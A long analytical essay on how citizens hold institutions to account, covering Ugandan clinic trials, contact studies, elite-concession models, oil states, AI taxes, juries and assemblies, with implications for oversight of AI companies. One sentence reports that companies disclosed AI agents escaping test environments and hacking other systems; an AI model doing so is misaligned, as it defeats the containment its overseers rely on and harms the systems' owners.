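A Ugandan trial that began in 2005 seemed to show that patients could hold clinics to account without auditors. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* describes how local organisations ran meetings around 25 rural clinics, chosen at random from 50. Residents received a report card on their clinic, including comparisons with others, and then agreed a plan with the staff. Staff absence fell by 13 percentage points from 47%. Deaths of children under five fell to 97 per 1,000 births, a third lower than the 144 around the other clinics.

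When the researchers later ran the meetings without report cards at a new set of clinics, little changed. Residents who had the cards picked problems that staff could fix, such as opening hours, while those without them mostly asked for things that only the government could supply, such as more money. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the original trial and confirmed that health workers had changed their behaviour and that people used the clinics more. The trial's reported fall of a third in child deaths is much more surprising, and 50 clinics is a small sample for such a result.

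In the larger follow-up, *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the original programme as closely as they could and tested it in a randomised trial across 187 health centres, interviewing 7,288 households. After 20 months, however, they found no effect on child deaths, use of the centres or how closely residents monitored staff. The monitoring estimate rules out a gain of more than about 0.06 standard deviations, or 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

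Care did improve slightly. Treatment quality rose by 0.07 SD, and centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Since residents had not put more pressure on the staff, Raffler and colleagues think the staff responded directly to the report cards and meetings. The improvement in treatment quality was nearly twice as large when local government officials attended the meetings. Their attendance was not randomised, so this is only suggestive evidence that they made a difference, but unlike the patients, they could discipline health workers.

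Low confidence may be one reason why residents did so little. Before the programme, 81% of household heads agreed that people like them had a say in how health centres provided care, but only about a third thought they had "some" or "a lot" of power to improve it. Answers depend so much on the question that former AmeriCorps members' confidence in dealing with local government also calls for caution. The meetings may have been too small, since fewer than one household in five had heard of them, though an average of 100 people attended each one. Raffler and colleagues point to two other obstacles. Residents could not tell whether a nurse was lazy or the government had failed to send supplies, and a nurse could always blame the supplies. They also had no way to punish a lazy nurse, even if they had known.

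Health in Uganda improved greatly in the decade between the trials, which may explain part of the gap in their results. In the follow-up, deaths did fall around health centres where they had been high at the start. Across similar trials in several countries, the programmes worked best where health was poorest. Only the original trial found clear evidence that citizen pressure caused the improvements.

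### Power and knowledge

The Javanese villagers had some formal power, because their meeting had to approve the accounts before the programme released the next payment. They could have held up a dishonest project, but they could not measure the gravel used. The Ugandan patients received detailed figures about their clinics but had no power over the staff. Participation achieved little in either place. In Java, theft of materials fell when the state sent people with the training to inspect a road and the authority to act on what they found.

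Citizens can manage without that help when a fault is obvious and the person it harms gains by complaining, as with unpaid wages. Voters can supply the punishment if the election is close. Raffler and colleagues cite an experiment by Grossman and Michelitch that gave Ugandan voters information about their politicians' performance. The politicians did better afterwards, but only in competitive seats.

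When software wrongly stops a welfare payment, the claimant notices and has every reason to object, as with the wages. But, as with the gravel, she cannot see the cause, which could be the software, the data or a new rule. An official can also blame the supplier, much as a nurse can blame the ministry. A meeting of claimants might get individual payments restored, but finding the fault in the software would probably take someone with a legal right to test it.

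### Can contact calm people who have reason to protest?

Oversight often starts with people who feel wronged, and friendly contact might make them feel less wronged. A Muslim worker with kind Hindu colleagues could conclude that discrimination is rarer than he thought, or feel awkward about joining a protest. Reimer and Sengupta (2022) pooled 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, after publishing their plan for the analysis.

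| Outcome | Average correlation with contact | 95% interval | Studies expected to find a positive link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing one's group as unjustly treated | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 31% |
| Taking or intending collective action | −0.06 | −0.13 to 0.02 | 36% |
| Supporting policies to help one's group | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.00 | 25% |

A correlation of −0.07 is small. Someone with one SD more contact than average would score about 0.07 SD lower, and contact accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. The link with perceived injustice was stronger, at −0.13, in studies that asked adults about friendly, direct contact, which is the kind national service tries to produce.

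Reimer and Sengupta warn against assuming that contact causes the difference. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from surveys that questioned people only once, and two came from experiments. Activists may avoid making friends in the group they are campaigning against. People with more money may both meet more members of the dominant group and suffer less discrimination.

Another explanation is that people with few friends in the dominant group protest more because its members have treated them worse, not because friendship makes people less willing to protest. People who have many pleasant encounters with a dominant group tend to have fewer insulting ones, and insults are a reason to protest. In studies that measured both kinds of contact, unpleasant contact was associated with more collective action (a correlation of 0.11), while pleasant contact had no association after adjustment for unpleasant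 contact.

The effect of contact also seems to depend on what people say to one another. In experiments that Reimer and Sengupta describe, contact made members of disadvantaged groups more willing to act when the other person acknowledged that the inequality was unjust. Inuit who had more exposure to other Canadians perceived more discrimination than those who lived in relative isolation, perhaps because they could see what other Canadians had that they lacked. Contact between disadvantaged groups has also been associated with more support for change. A service programme that put migrants and poor white teenagers on the same team could therefore help them discover that they share a complaint about a benefits office, especially if its leaders allowed them to talk about it. If the leaders insisted on harmony, the programme might have the opposite effect.

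The analysis covers only the disadvantaged group. Contact might also lead members of the dominant group to join a campaign they would otherwise have ignored, and a complete account would have to weigh those recruits against any protesters lost.

### Whom do citizens need to trust?

Collective oversight seems to require trust between citizens more than trust in the people they oversee. The claimants in the welfare example have to rely on one another, but they gain nothing by trusting the office that stopped their payments.

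Greater satisfaction with an institution can be misleading. In the Ugandan follow-up, patients' satisfaction with their care rose by 0.08 SD, although their health had not improved. They may have been responding to a slight improvement in care, but Raffler and colleagues also mention the possibility that being consulted makes people more satisfied even if nothing else changes. An AI company might similarly win approval by holding friendly public meetings without changing its product.

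Some evidence suggests that divisions between citizens hinder oversight. In the original Ugandan trial, according to J-PAL, residents of ethnically mixed or unequal communities monitored their clinics less than those in more uniform ones. This is what one would expect if people hesitate to act with neighbours they do not trust. However, this was a comparison within a small trial, and nobody measured trust or tried to raise it.

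Whether raising generalised trust would lead people to scrutinise officials more effectively remains largely untested. None of the other studies fills this gap, since Nannicini and colleagues counted blood donations, Satyanath and colleagues counted clubs, and Olken counted invitations and missing money. Good design can also make up for missing trust. Javanese villagers who feared retaliation could still criticise a project because the forms were anonymous and went into sealed boxes.

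### Controlling AI companies in late 2026

Voters, regulators and presidents have all tried to influence AI companies in 2026, with different amounts of power and knowledge.

Elections gave American voters a blunt way to hold the powerful to account. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), recounts that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and that Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well, and Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely.

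Any such law would still need President Trump's signature. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations…* (November 2026). Voters also had limited choice, as under the Italian closed list. Someone who wanted stricter AI rules had to choose a candidate who also held views on taxes, immigration and other issues, and no ballot let voters remove a company's chief executive.

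The European Union has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026 its executive body, the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*, August 2026). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

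The Commission can impose the kind of penalty that Ugandan patients could not. But this case became known partly because the companies reported it, as if Olken had relied on the villages' own accounts. Some lawyers also dispute the Commission's power here, arguing that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

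The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the White House said in early December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline puts into practice commitments from September. Outside auditors could supply the expertise that citizens lack, but unlike the auditors in Java, they will be hired by the companies they audit. Olken worried that even state auditors might become easier to bribe after dealing with the same villages for years, and suggested rotating them. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a legal reason to be lenient. Much will depend on who sees the findings and what happens to a company that fails.

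Surveys show plenty of public unease about AI for politicians to act on. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Gallup's June figures showed that few Americans had confidence in large technology companies, and even fewer in Congress, which would have to write the rules. Americans therefore don't need to be persuaded to distrust AI companies, and their unease hasn't depended on faith in Congress. But a feeling that AI is moving too fast is still far from agreement on a particular law.

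People who work on AI and democracy tend to point to shortages of capacity and information. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports 40 interviews from 2025 with researchers, campaigners, funders and policy experts. Some questioned whether American state legislators had the expertise to keep up with AI, or the capacity to ensure their laws were enforced. Many noted that most data on AI's effects on jobs comes from the companies. Shevin and colleagues conclude that independent measurement has to come before meaningful regulation. Agreement among the participants is weak evidence that they are right, because the interviews included few people close to the Trump administration and no venture capitalists, and were commissioned by a foundation that funds some of the groups discussed. But the point about measurement fits the experiments in Java and Uganda.

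Organisation, expertise and legal power seem to explain the events of 2026 better than trust does, though there are few cases to judge from. European officials could threaten fines because a law let them. Groups favouring AI safety did well with American voters, who had very little confidence in their country's institutions. Trust between citizens may have helped those groups recruit volunteers and donors, but no study has tested this.

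Earlier campaigns to control a new technology also relied on organisation and powerful allies. On the RAND podcast, Mazarr described the British reform movements that began in the 1830s and won changes such as limits on child labour. These movements usually brought together popular activists and members of the elite who had come to think reform was essential. The reforms took most of a century, even though factory workers could see the machines that injured them. Mazarr thinks people have a few years to work out the equivalent for AI, and said in June 2026 that the process had not really started.

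## Can civic trust replace the bargaining power that comes from being needed?

British factory owners resisted limits on child labour for decades, but they never stopped needing workers, as an employer or government that relied on AI might. Even if national service taught a whole generation to trust one another and to run a campaign, companies and governments could still ignore these people if they needed little help from them to make profits and raise revenue. Better evidence that service builds trust would not answer this objection, because it applies even if service does build trust.

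### Taxes, compliance and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on two older theories of why states respond to their people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers became more responsive largely because they depended on their subjects for money and soldiers, and had to bargain for them. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that states cannot collect taxes by force alone, because watching every taxpayer would cost too much. They need most people to pay more or less willingly, and people are more willing when they think the government keeps its promises and their neighbours pay too.

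Alesina, Reich and Riboni apply similar reasoning to soldiers in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). From the late eighteenth century, states replaced mercenaries with conscripts. To persuade the population to fight, elites provided more public services, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) adds that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, so rulers had a reason to offer them political rights.

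### When does an elite concede?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich would give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Britain extended voting rights in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. They argue that the rich extended the vote because they feared a revolution and could not prevent one by promising money.

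In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years the poor can overthrow the government and seize the economy, although the fighting destroys part of it. In other years they have no chance. The rich can hand out money, extend the vote or do nothing. Money is a weak offer because the rich can stop paying once the danger has passed. If the poor could threaten a revolution only one year in ten, a promise of £1,000 a year would be worth about £100 a year to them, because they would expect to receive it only in those years. The vote is worth more because it lets them set taxes in the quiet years as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize they shared that year, calls this difficulty with promises a commitment problem.

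In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor are more likely to win the vote if they can threaten revolution only rarely. If they can threaten it often, the rich will have to keep paying them, so the promise to pay becomes believable and the rich can avoid extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state. On this reasoning, workers who expect AI to replace them should put little faith in promises of future income and ask for lasting power instead, because their threat will soon disappear.

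An elite can also use force. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) describes three kinds of elite. A weak elite cannot stop a revolution, so it has to grant full democracy. A flexible elite loses something by repressing the public, and makes a limited concession if it would lose less that way. A tough elite loses nothing by repressing people, so it concedes nothing. AI surveillance and weapons could turn a weak or flexible elite into a tough one.

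In that model, repression always works for an elite that can afford it. A slightly longer version of the condition also covers strikes and protests that may or may not happen. An elite concedes if

C < R + pL

C is the cost of the concession, R is the cost of holding out (such as paying for guards or replacement workers), p is the probability that people carry out their threat anyway, and L is what the elite loses if they do.

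Suppose dockers want a safety programme that would cost their employer £10 million. If the company refused, it would spend £6 million on guards and temporary staff and face a 20% chance of a strike that costs £40 million. The expected cost of refusing is 6 + (0.2 × 40), or £14 million, so the company agrees to the programme. If it had already automated most of the cranes, the guards and temporary staff might cost £3 million and a strike £10 million. With the same chance of a strike, refusing would then cost an expected £5 million, so the company would refuse.

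| Situation | Holding out (R) | Chance of strike (p) | Loss from strike (L) | Cost of refusing | Does the company pay £10m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £6m | 20% | £40m | £14m | Yes |
| After automation | £3m | 20% | £10m | £5m | No |
| After automation, with more trust | £3m | 60% | £10m | £9m | No |
| Almost full automation, certain strike | £3m | 100% | £5m | £8m | No |

Dockers who trust one another are more likely to walk out together, so trust raises p. Before automation, raising p from 20% to 60% would have added £16 million to the company's expected cost of refusing. Afterwards it adds only £4 million. The dockers could still win by making a strike more than 70% likely, but once a strike costs the company only £5 million, they would lose even if a strike were certain.

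The cost of conceding could also change. Owners who grew much richer through AI might not mind spending £10 million, so people with no leverage could still receive generous payments. However, Acemoglu and Robinson's 1999 model predicts more repression where inequality is higher, because democracy costs the rich more there. An AI elite might therefore give away money readily but refuse to give up control, and it could stop the payments later.

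These models leave out the possibility that people in power sometimes concede because they think it is right. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped to extend the vote, especially to women. But they think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending it to poorer men in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested this idea by checking whether European countries extended the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence consistent with it, and some evidence that wars also led to reform.

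### What mass armies won

If rulers make concessions because they need soldiers, people should have gained more when armies grew and perhaps lost something when they shrank. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that technology largely determined the size of armies. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land or carry its food by wagon. After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, great powers at war mobilised a share of their population about 2 percentage points higher than before. The eighteenth-century average had been 1.6%. After 1970, as guided missiles allowed precise strikes from a distance, the share fell by about the same amount.

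The evidence is strong for railways but weaker for missiles. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars.

Conscription made it more likely that more men would gain the vote, but only during wars. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) found this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, which examined countries where some men still lacked the vote and counted 47 extensions of male suffrage in 1,371 country-years. Conscription had no effect on votes for women, who were rarely conscripted, or on other democratic reforms. This pattern suggests that rulers granted votes in exchange for military service. If they had instead feared that armed conscripts would revolt, the reforms should have been broader and come mostly after wars, when the soldiers returned home.

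Conscription in peacetime did not bring the same gains, which is discouraging for national service. Governments seem to have extended the vote when they were asking men to risk their lives, and a year of tutoring or building flood walls is a much smaller sacrifice.

Mass war also raised taxes on the rich. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) collects top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mobilising a mass army was associated with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher, while giving all men the vote had no such effect. In Britain, the total tax burden on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% in 1913 to 42.5% in 1918, but on an income of £100 it rose only from 5.4% to 9.9%. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, labour groups demanded the "conscription of wealth", and ministers introduced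 an income tax in July.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that these taxes came about because voters saw higher taxes on the rich as fair compensation for the sacrifices of people who had to fight, not because soldiers bargained for them. The most financially desperate governments did not tax the rich most heavily, and the increases tended to be larger in democracies, although one of their two main analyses leaves that difference uncertain. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) find that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If AI greatly enriched a small elite, even a strong claim to fairness might fail.

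If fairness mattered more than bargaining, people could keep some influence after governments stopped needing them. National service might help, because young people who had given up a year could reasonably ask AI companies to contribute too. But a year of civilian work is a much smaller sacrifice than fighting in the trenches. Scheve and Stasavage also warn that such arguments cannot be invented "out of thin air". In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said that drones and professional soldiers will probably fight future wars, and a return to the high tax rates of the post-war era is unlikely.

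People in established democracies kept the vote after mass armies declined. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model assumes that elites cannot take voting rights back, on the grounds that this is difficult once political parties exist. The survival of voting rights is the most hopeful part of this history because it suggests that rights can outlast the need that produced them. However, these governments still needed millions of workers and taxpayers.

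### Does oil income weaken democracy?

Oil-funded states are a test of what happens when governments stop needing their people's taxes. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay supporters, so the public has less reason to demand a say and less to bargain with. Ross's research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

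Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, so a researcher who simply compares them can mistake the effects of history or geography for effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that some of their results even suggested a "resource blessing".

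Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratisation depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, they did so at five times the rate.

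Andersen and Ross have the better argument for the period since 1980. Haber and Menaldo pointed out that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil made much more progress. Andersen and Ross split their data to follow a known change in who received the oil money, and any year from 1982 to 1990 gives the same result, so it is less likely that they chose the date to suit their argument.

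The finding is about authoritarian countries that failed to become democracies and does not show that oil destroys existing democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. An established democracy that came to depend on AI revenue might be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

### How similar are these cases to an economy run on AI?

Each case removed some of the reasons for those in power to listen, but left others in place.

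| What those in power need from people | After mass armies | In an oil state | If AI did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | Much less | Varies | Much less |
| Taxes on earnings | Yes | Little | Little |
| Labour | Yes | Yes, though partly from migrants | Little |
| Compliance with the law | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easier to enforce |

Oil states come closer to the danger because their governments have income that does not depend on most people's work. But people still run the ministries and police the streets. An economy in which AI did most of the work would reduce the need for people further than either case, so it is only limited reassurance that voting rights outlasted mass armies and that Norway has remained a democracy.

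AI companies may also need people in ways that oil companies do not. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners, while a company that sells AI services to households loses money if they cancel. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and often the consent of local people. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that local resistance and other obstacles blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in one quarter of 2025, and says that this "friction creates leverage". Residents have this leverage even if none of them works in the industry. It is probably greatest before construction, since a town that has approved a data centre has much less to withhold.

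The history of oil also shows that it matters who receives the profits. If AI companies kept most of them, as foreign oil companies did before the 1970s, governments might still need to tax ordinary people, but those people would have less income to tax. If governments took a large share, they could support everyone, but they would begin to resemble the oil states of the 1980s.

### Would service make people harder to ignore?

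Whether national service creates leverage depends on what would happen if everyone in the programme stopped work. If a country relied on 50,000 young people to care for frail patients and had nobody else to do it, the government would notice a strike within hours. But if it paid them to count trees that a drone had already counted, it could cancel the scheme and save money. Invented work might still give people company and a routine, but they would have little leverage because they would depend on a government that had little need for them.

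Care and disaster response are the most plausible examples of civilian work that a state would still need people to do. Robots may be slow to master some of it, and patients may prefer a person even when a machine is competent. But a strike by carers would harm patients before it hurt the government, so many carers would hesitate to walk out. If service is compulsory, the state can also punish anyone who refuses. And a government could use service members to replace paid carers who strike, which would reduce the leverage those carers had.

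Human soldiers and police matter because they can refuse orders to attack the public, and a service scheme could help by keeping these forces broadly representative of the population. General George Marshall, who led the US Army in the Second World War, called the citizen-soldier "the guarantee against such a misuse of power". But Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscription protects democracies from coups. Conscripts might still do more to prevent a massacre than a coup, because officers can organise a coup without most conscripts knowing. Conscripts would provide little protection if the force could act without them, as it could if 20,000 recruits served as a ceremonial guard alongside autonomous weapons.

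### What trust can still do

Trust can help people use whatever leverage they have left. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that poor people might not join a revolution because each expects the others to stay at home, but they leave this problem out of their model. In real life it is often decisive. Cancelling an AI subscription achieves nothing if one household does it alone, but it might change a company's policy if a million do it in the same week. People are more likely to join in if they believe others will, and they can come to believe this through friends in other towns or a club that has organised something before.

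This argument is strongest while AI has replaced only some workers. If half the dockers still have jobs that matter, solidarity could decide whether a strike succeeds. Trust could also help voters resist attempts to divide them, such as a government offering one region generous payments not to support another. A service programme that created friendships across regions might then make a difference, even if its average effect on trust was small.

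The argument fails if rulers can absorb the losses from anything the public does, or use surveillance to stop protests early. Trust therefore increases the effect of leverage but cannot create it, and a programme to build trust would do the most good if it began well before AI replaced most workers.

### Taxes, ownership and human decision-makers

Other proposals try to preserve leverage directly, or at least to share out the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend researching a tax on AI use. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. A government could add, say, 10% to the bills of customers in its country, even if the data centre is abroad. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts against their own records. If that failed, auditors would charge a standard rate for each kind of model or inspect the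 model itself.

Irwin and colleagues would apply the tax only above a revenue threshold, because AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes or invest less. They say countries would do better to act as a group, because the United States or China might retaliate, as Washington did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. They admit that outsiders do not yet have reliable ways to check token counts, and that companies running their own copies of open models could avoid the tax.

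A more basic problem is that tax revenue does not give people leverage. Irwin and colleagues recognise that a state living on AI taxes could come to resemble an oil state, and they want governments to pass the tax before that happens. But even if the tax passed early, the state would still depend on AI companies. The tax could preserve some leverage if it made firms slower to replace people. However, it would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses buying AI for their own use, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI might pay nothing extra.

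To broaden ownership, the CSIS essay proposes requiring new companies that have federal support and a certain amount of AI in their business to give workers shares, and giving people economic rights over their data. Large data-centre companies would provide cheap computing power to local schools and businesses in return for federal permits and support. The essay estimates that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

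Shares would give people income and perhaps a vote at company meetings. But a worker can stop working, whereas a small shareholder who sells only passes the shares to someone else. A national wealth fund, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for in April 2026, could hold enough shares to influence a company, but the government would probably control the votes, so the public would first have to control the government. Access to computing power might be more useful for oversight if it let a university or newspaper test an AI system independently, but a company could withdraw it unless the permit required permanent access.

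A law could allow only a person to stop someone's welfare payments, sentence a defendant or order the use of force. This comes closest to preserving bargaining power, because the institution could not lawfully act if enough people refused. But rivals without such a rule could act faster, and a company could move its work abroad.

The requirement could also become a formality. An official who has 30 seconds to review each AI recommendation will approve nearly all of them, and so will one who risks dismissal for saying no. For the requirement to be a real check, the law would have to give officials enough time, access to the evidence and protection when they refuse. It would also have to spread decisions among many people, because a government can replace three uncooperative officials much more easily than 3,000. National service could help recruit and train these officials, although a 19-year-old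 on a one-year placement would be poorly equipped to overrule an expert AI system.

Of these measures, required human decisions offer the most leverage, and taxes on AI use probably offer the least. But a legislature could repeal any of them, and the people who would gain most from repeal might by then be richer and less dependent on everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning therefore implies that it is better to secure such rules while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, and to make the rules hard to reverse, for instance by writing them into a constitution. The risk is that a rule written for the AI of 2026 could fit later systems badly and be just as hard to correct.

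## Which other institutions bring different people together, and do they work better?

A criminal jury already works much like a rule that only people may make certain decisions. If an American accused of a serious crime insists on a jury, the state cannot convict them unless a group of ordinary citizens agrees. Juries also bring together people who did not choose one another, as do mixed schools, citizens' assemblies and some programmes that create jobs or arrange conversations. Most of these take far less time than a year of national service, or use time that people already spend at school or work, so they could be more worthwhile even if their effect is smaller.

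### Jury service

Jury service might make people more likely to vote, since both involve taking part in public decisions. Gastil, Deess and colleagues tested this in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008). They collected court records for 13,237 jurors in eight American counties, mostly from the late 1990s, and matched 65% of them to voting records. Some of the trials ended before the jury could deliberate, for example because the two sides settled or the judge declared a mistrial. Jurors have little influence over that, so the jurors in those trials are a reasonable comparison group for those who deliberated.

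The researchers found that deliberating on a criminal jury raised later turnout among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections. The increase was about 4 percentage points if the jury reached a verdict and about 7 if it deadlocked on at least one charge. The typical juror's voting record covered five years after the trial. The researchers detected no effect on people who already voted regularly or on jurors who decided civil lawsuits.

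Hung juries deliberated for nine hours on average, and juries that reached a verdict for three and a half, so a long argument may make a stronger impression on jurors than a quick decision. In interviews, nine of 12 jurors brought up voting as a similar duty without being asked about it.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Gastil and colleagues used a lenient statistical test, and on their published figures neither the 4-point nor the 7-point effect would meet the usual 5% standard. They attribute the gain to deliberation because they detected none among alternates, who hear the case but don't deliberate. But their estimate for alternates was about 2 points, too imprecise to distinguish from 4. In the study's favour, they had predicted that criminal trials and infrequent voters would show the largest effects, and their smaller pilot study had found a gain of 7.7 points. Even a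 4-point effect over five years would be large for a few days in court.

Courts summon people whether or not they care about politics, which most civilian service programmes cannot do. However, the number of trials limits how many people serve. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a government cannot reasonably hold more trials to raise voter turnout.

A jury's verdict is binding, so jurors have a formal power that no service programme gives its members, but only over one case at a time. They could make an AI company pay damages to someone its product had injured, but they could not write the rules for its later products. Such a case would also go to a civil jury, and serving on civil juries had no detectable effect on voting.

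### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to study an issue and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but it measures how participants' opinions change and does not ask them to agree.

The best-known American example is "America in One Room". In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. Another 844 voters answered the surveys without attending. By the end, the average Republican and Democratic positions had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals.

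Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared the two groups again ten months later. By then, the participants' policy views and feelings about the other party had largely returned to where they started. But participants were still more likely than the comparison group to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They also followed the election campaign more closely and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress.

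A year after the event, 91% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, compared with 86% of the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues report these figures as the shares who intended to vote. But almost the same share of each group planned to stay at home or choose a minor candidate, at 5.2% of participants and 4.8% of the comparison group. The gap came from people who were undecided or did not answer, who made up about 4% of participants and 10% of the comparison group. Participants were therefore more decided, but not clearly more likely to vote. Fishkin and colleagues also estimate that following the campaign more closely added about 2.5 percentage points to participants' intention to vote. This estimate assumes that nothing else made people both follow the campaign and plan to vote.

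The two groups also differed from the start. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the comparison group, and participants held somewhat more liberal views. These differences may partly explain the most striking result, Biden's lead over Trump of 28 points among participants and only 4 in the comparison group.

Fishkin and colleagues point out that fading opinions are not a problem if the purpose is to advise a government, because the government needs to know only what people think while the arguments are fresh. An assembly could therefore help with oversight even if its members later forgot most of what they learned. Its influence depends on what politicians have agreed to do with its advice. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after its Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the law, and voters approved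 the change. An assembly on AI would need a similar commitment. It would also need independent tests of the systems it was discussing, or it would have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### Mixed schools

Schools can mix people for years, and researchers can follow the pupils well into adulthood. Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large school district in North Carolina, had bused children between neighbourhoods since the 1970s to keep its schools racially balanced. It stopped in 2002 and drew new school boundaries, some of which cut through neighbourhoods. Billings, Chyn and Haggag (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity*, studied 35,757 pupils, comparing those who had lived in the same small area but on opposite sides of a new boundary.

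Billings and colleagues checked voter records in 2019, when the former pupils were 29 on average. White children whose assigned school had a 10-percentage-point higher share of minority pupils were 1.9 points less likely to be registered as Republicans as adults. About 16% of the white former pupils were registered Republicans, so this is a 12% relative drop. Many families had moved or chosen a different school, so a 10-point difference in the assigned school raised the share of minority pupils in the school children actually attended by only about 2.5 points. The effect of attending school with more minority pupils could therefore be considerably larger, though the researchers did not try to calculate it.

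Mixing did not clearly change whether people voted. White pupils assigned to the more mixed schools were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have voted in any national general election from 2010 to 2018, but this could be due to chance. Minority pupils' turnout did not change detectably either. A shift from one party to another suggests that school can shape people's politics for at least 15 years, though the shift is neither a gain nor a loss for oversight.

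Billings and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that contact reduced racial prejudice, although they did not measure it. Evidence from Louisville, Kentucky, suggests another possibility. After a federal court ordered the area's schools to desegregate in 1975, the district used the first letter of white pupils' surnames to decide whether and when to bus them to an inner-city school. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Tuttle (2025), in *A Different World*, found that white men assigned to busing were about 3 percentage points more likely to be registered Democrats more than forty years later.

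Contact between races cannot easily explain this difference, because the plan evened out the racial mix across all the schools, so white pupils who stayed in the suburbs had black classmates too. In a survey of more than 500 former pupils, Kaplan and colleagues found no effect of busing on racial prejudice. But those assigned to busing remembered more poverty at school and were about 0.4 SD less likely to believe that success is earned rather than a matter of luck. Seeing how poorer people lived may have changed them more than meeting people of another race did. The same could be true in Charlotte, where minority pupils tended to come from poorer families. If so, a service programme might achieve more by sending people to work in a poorer district than by mixing the members of each team.

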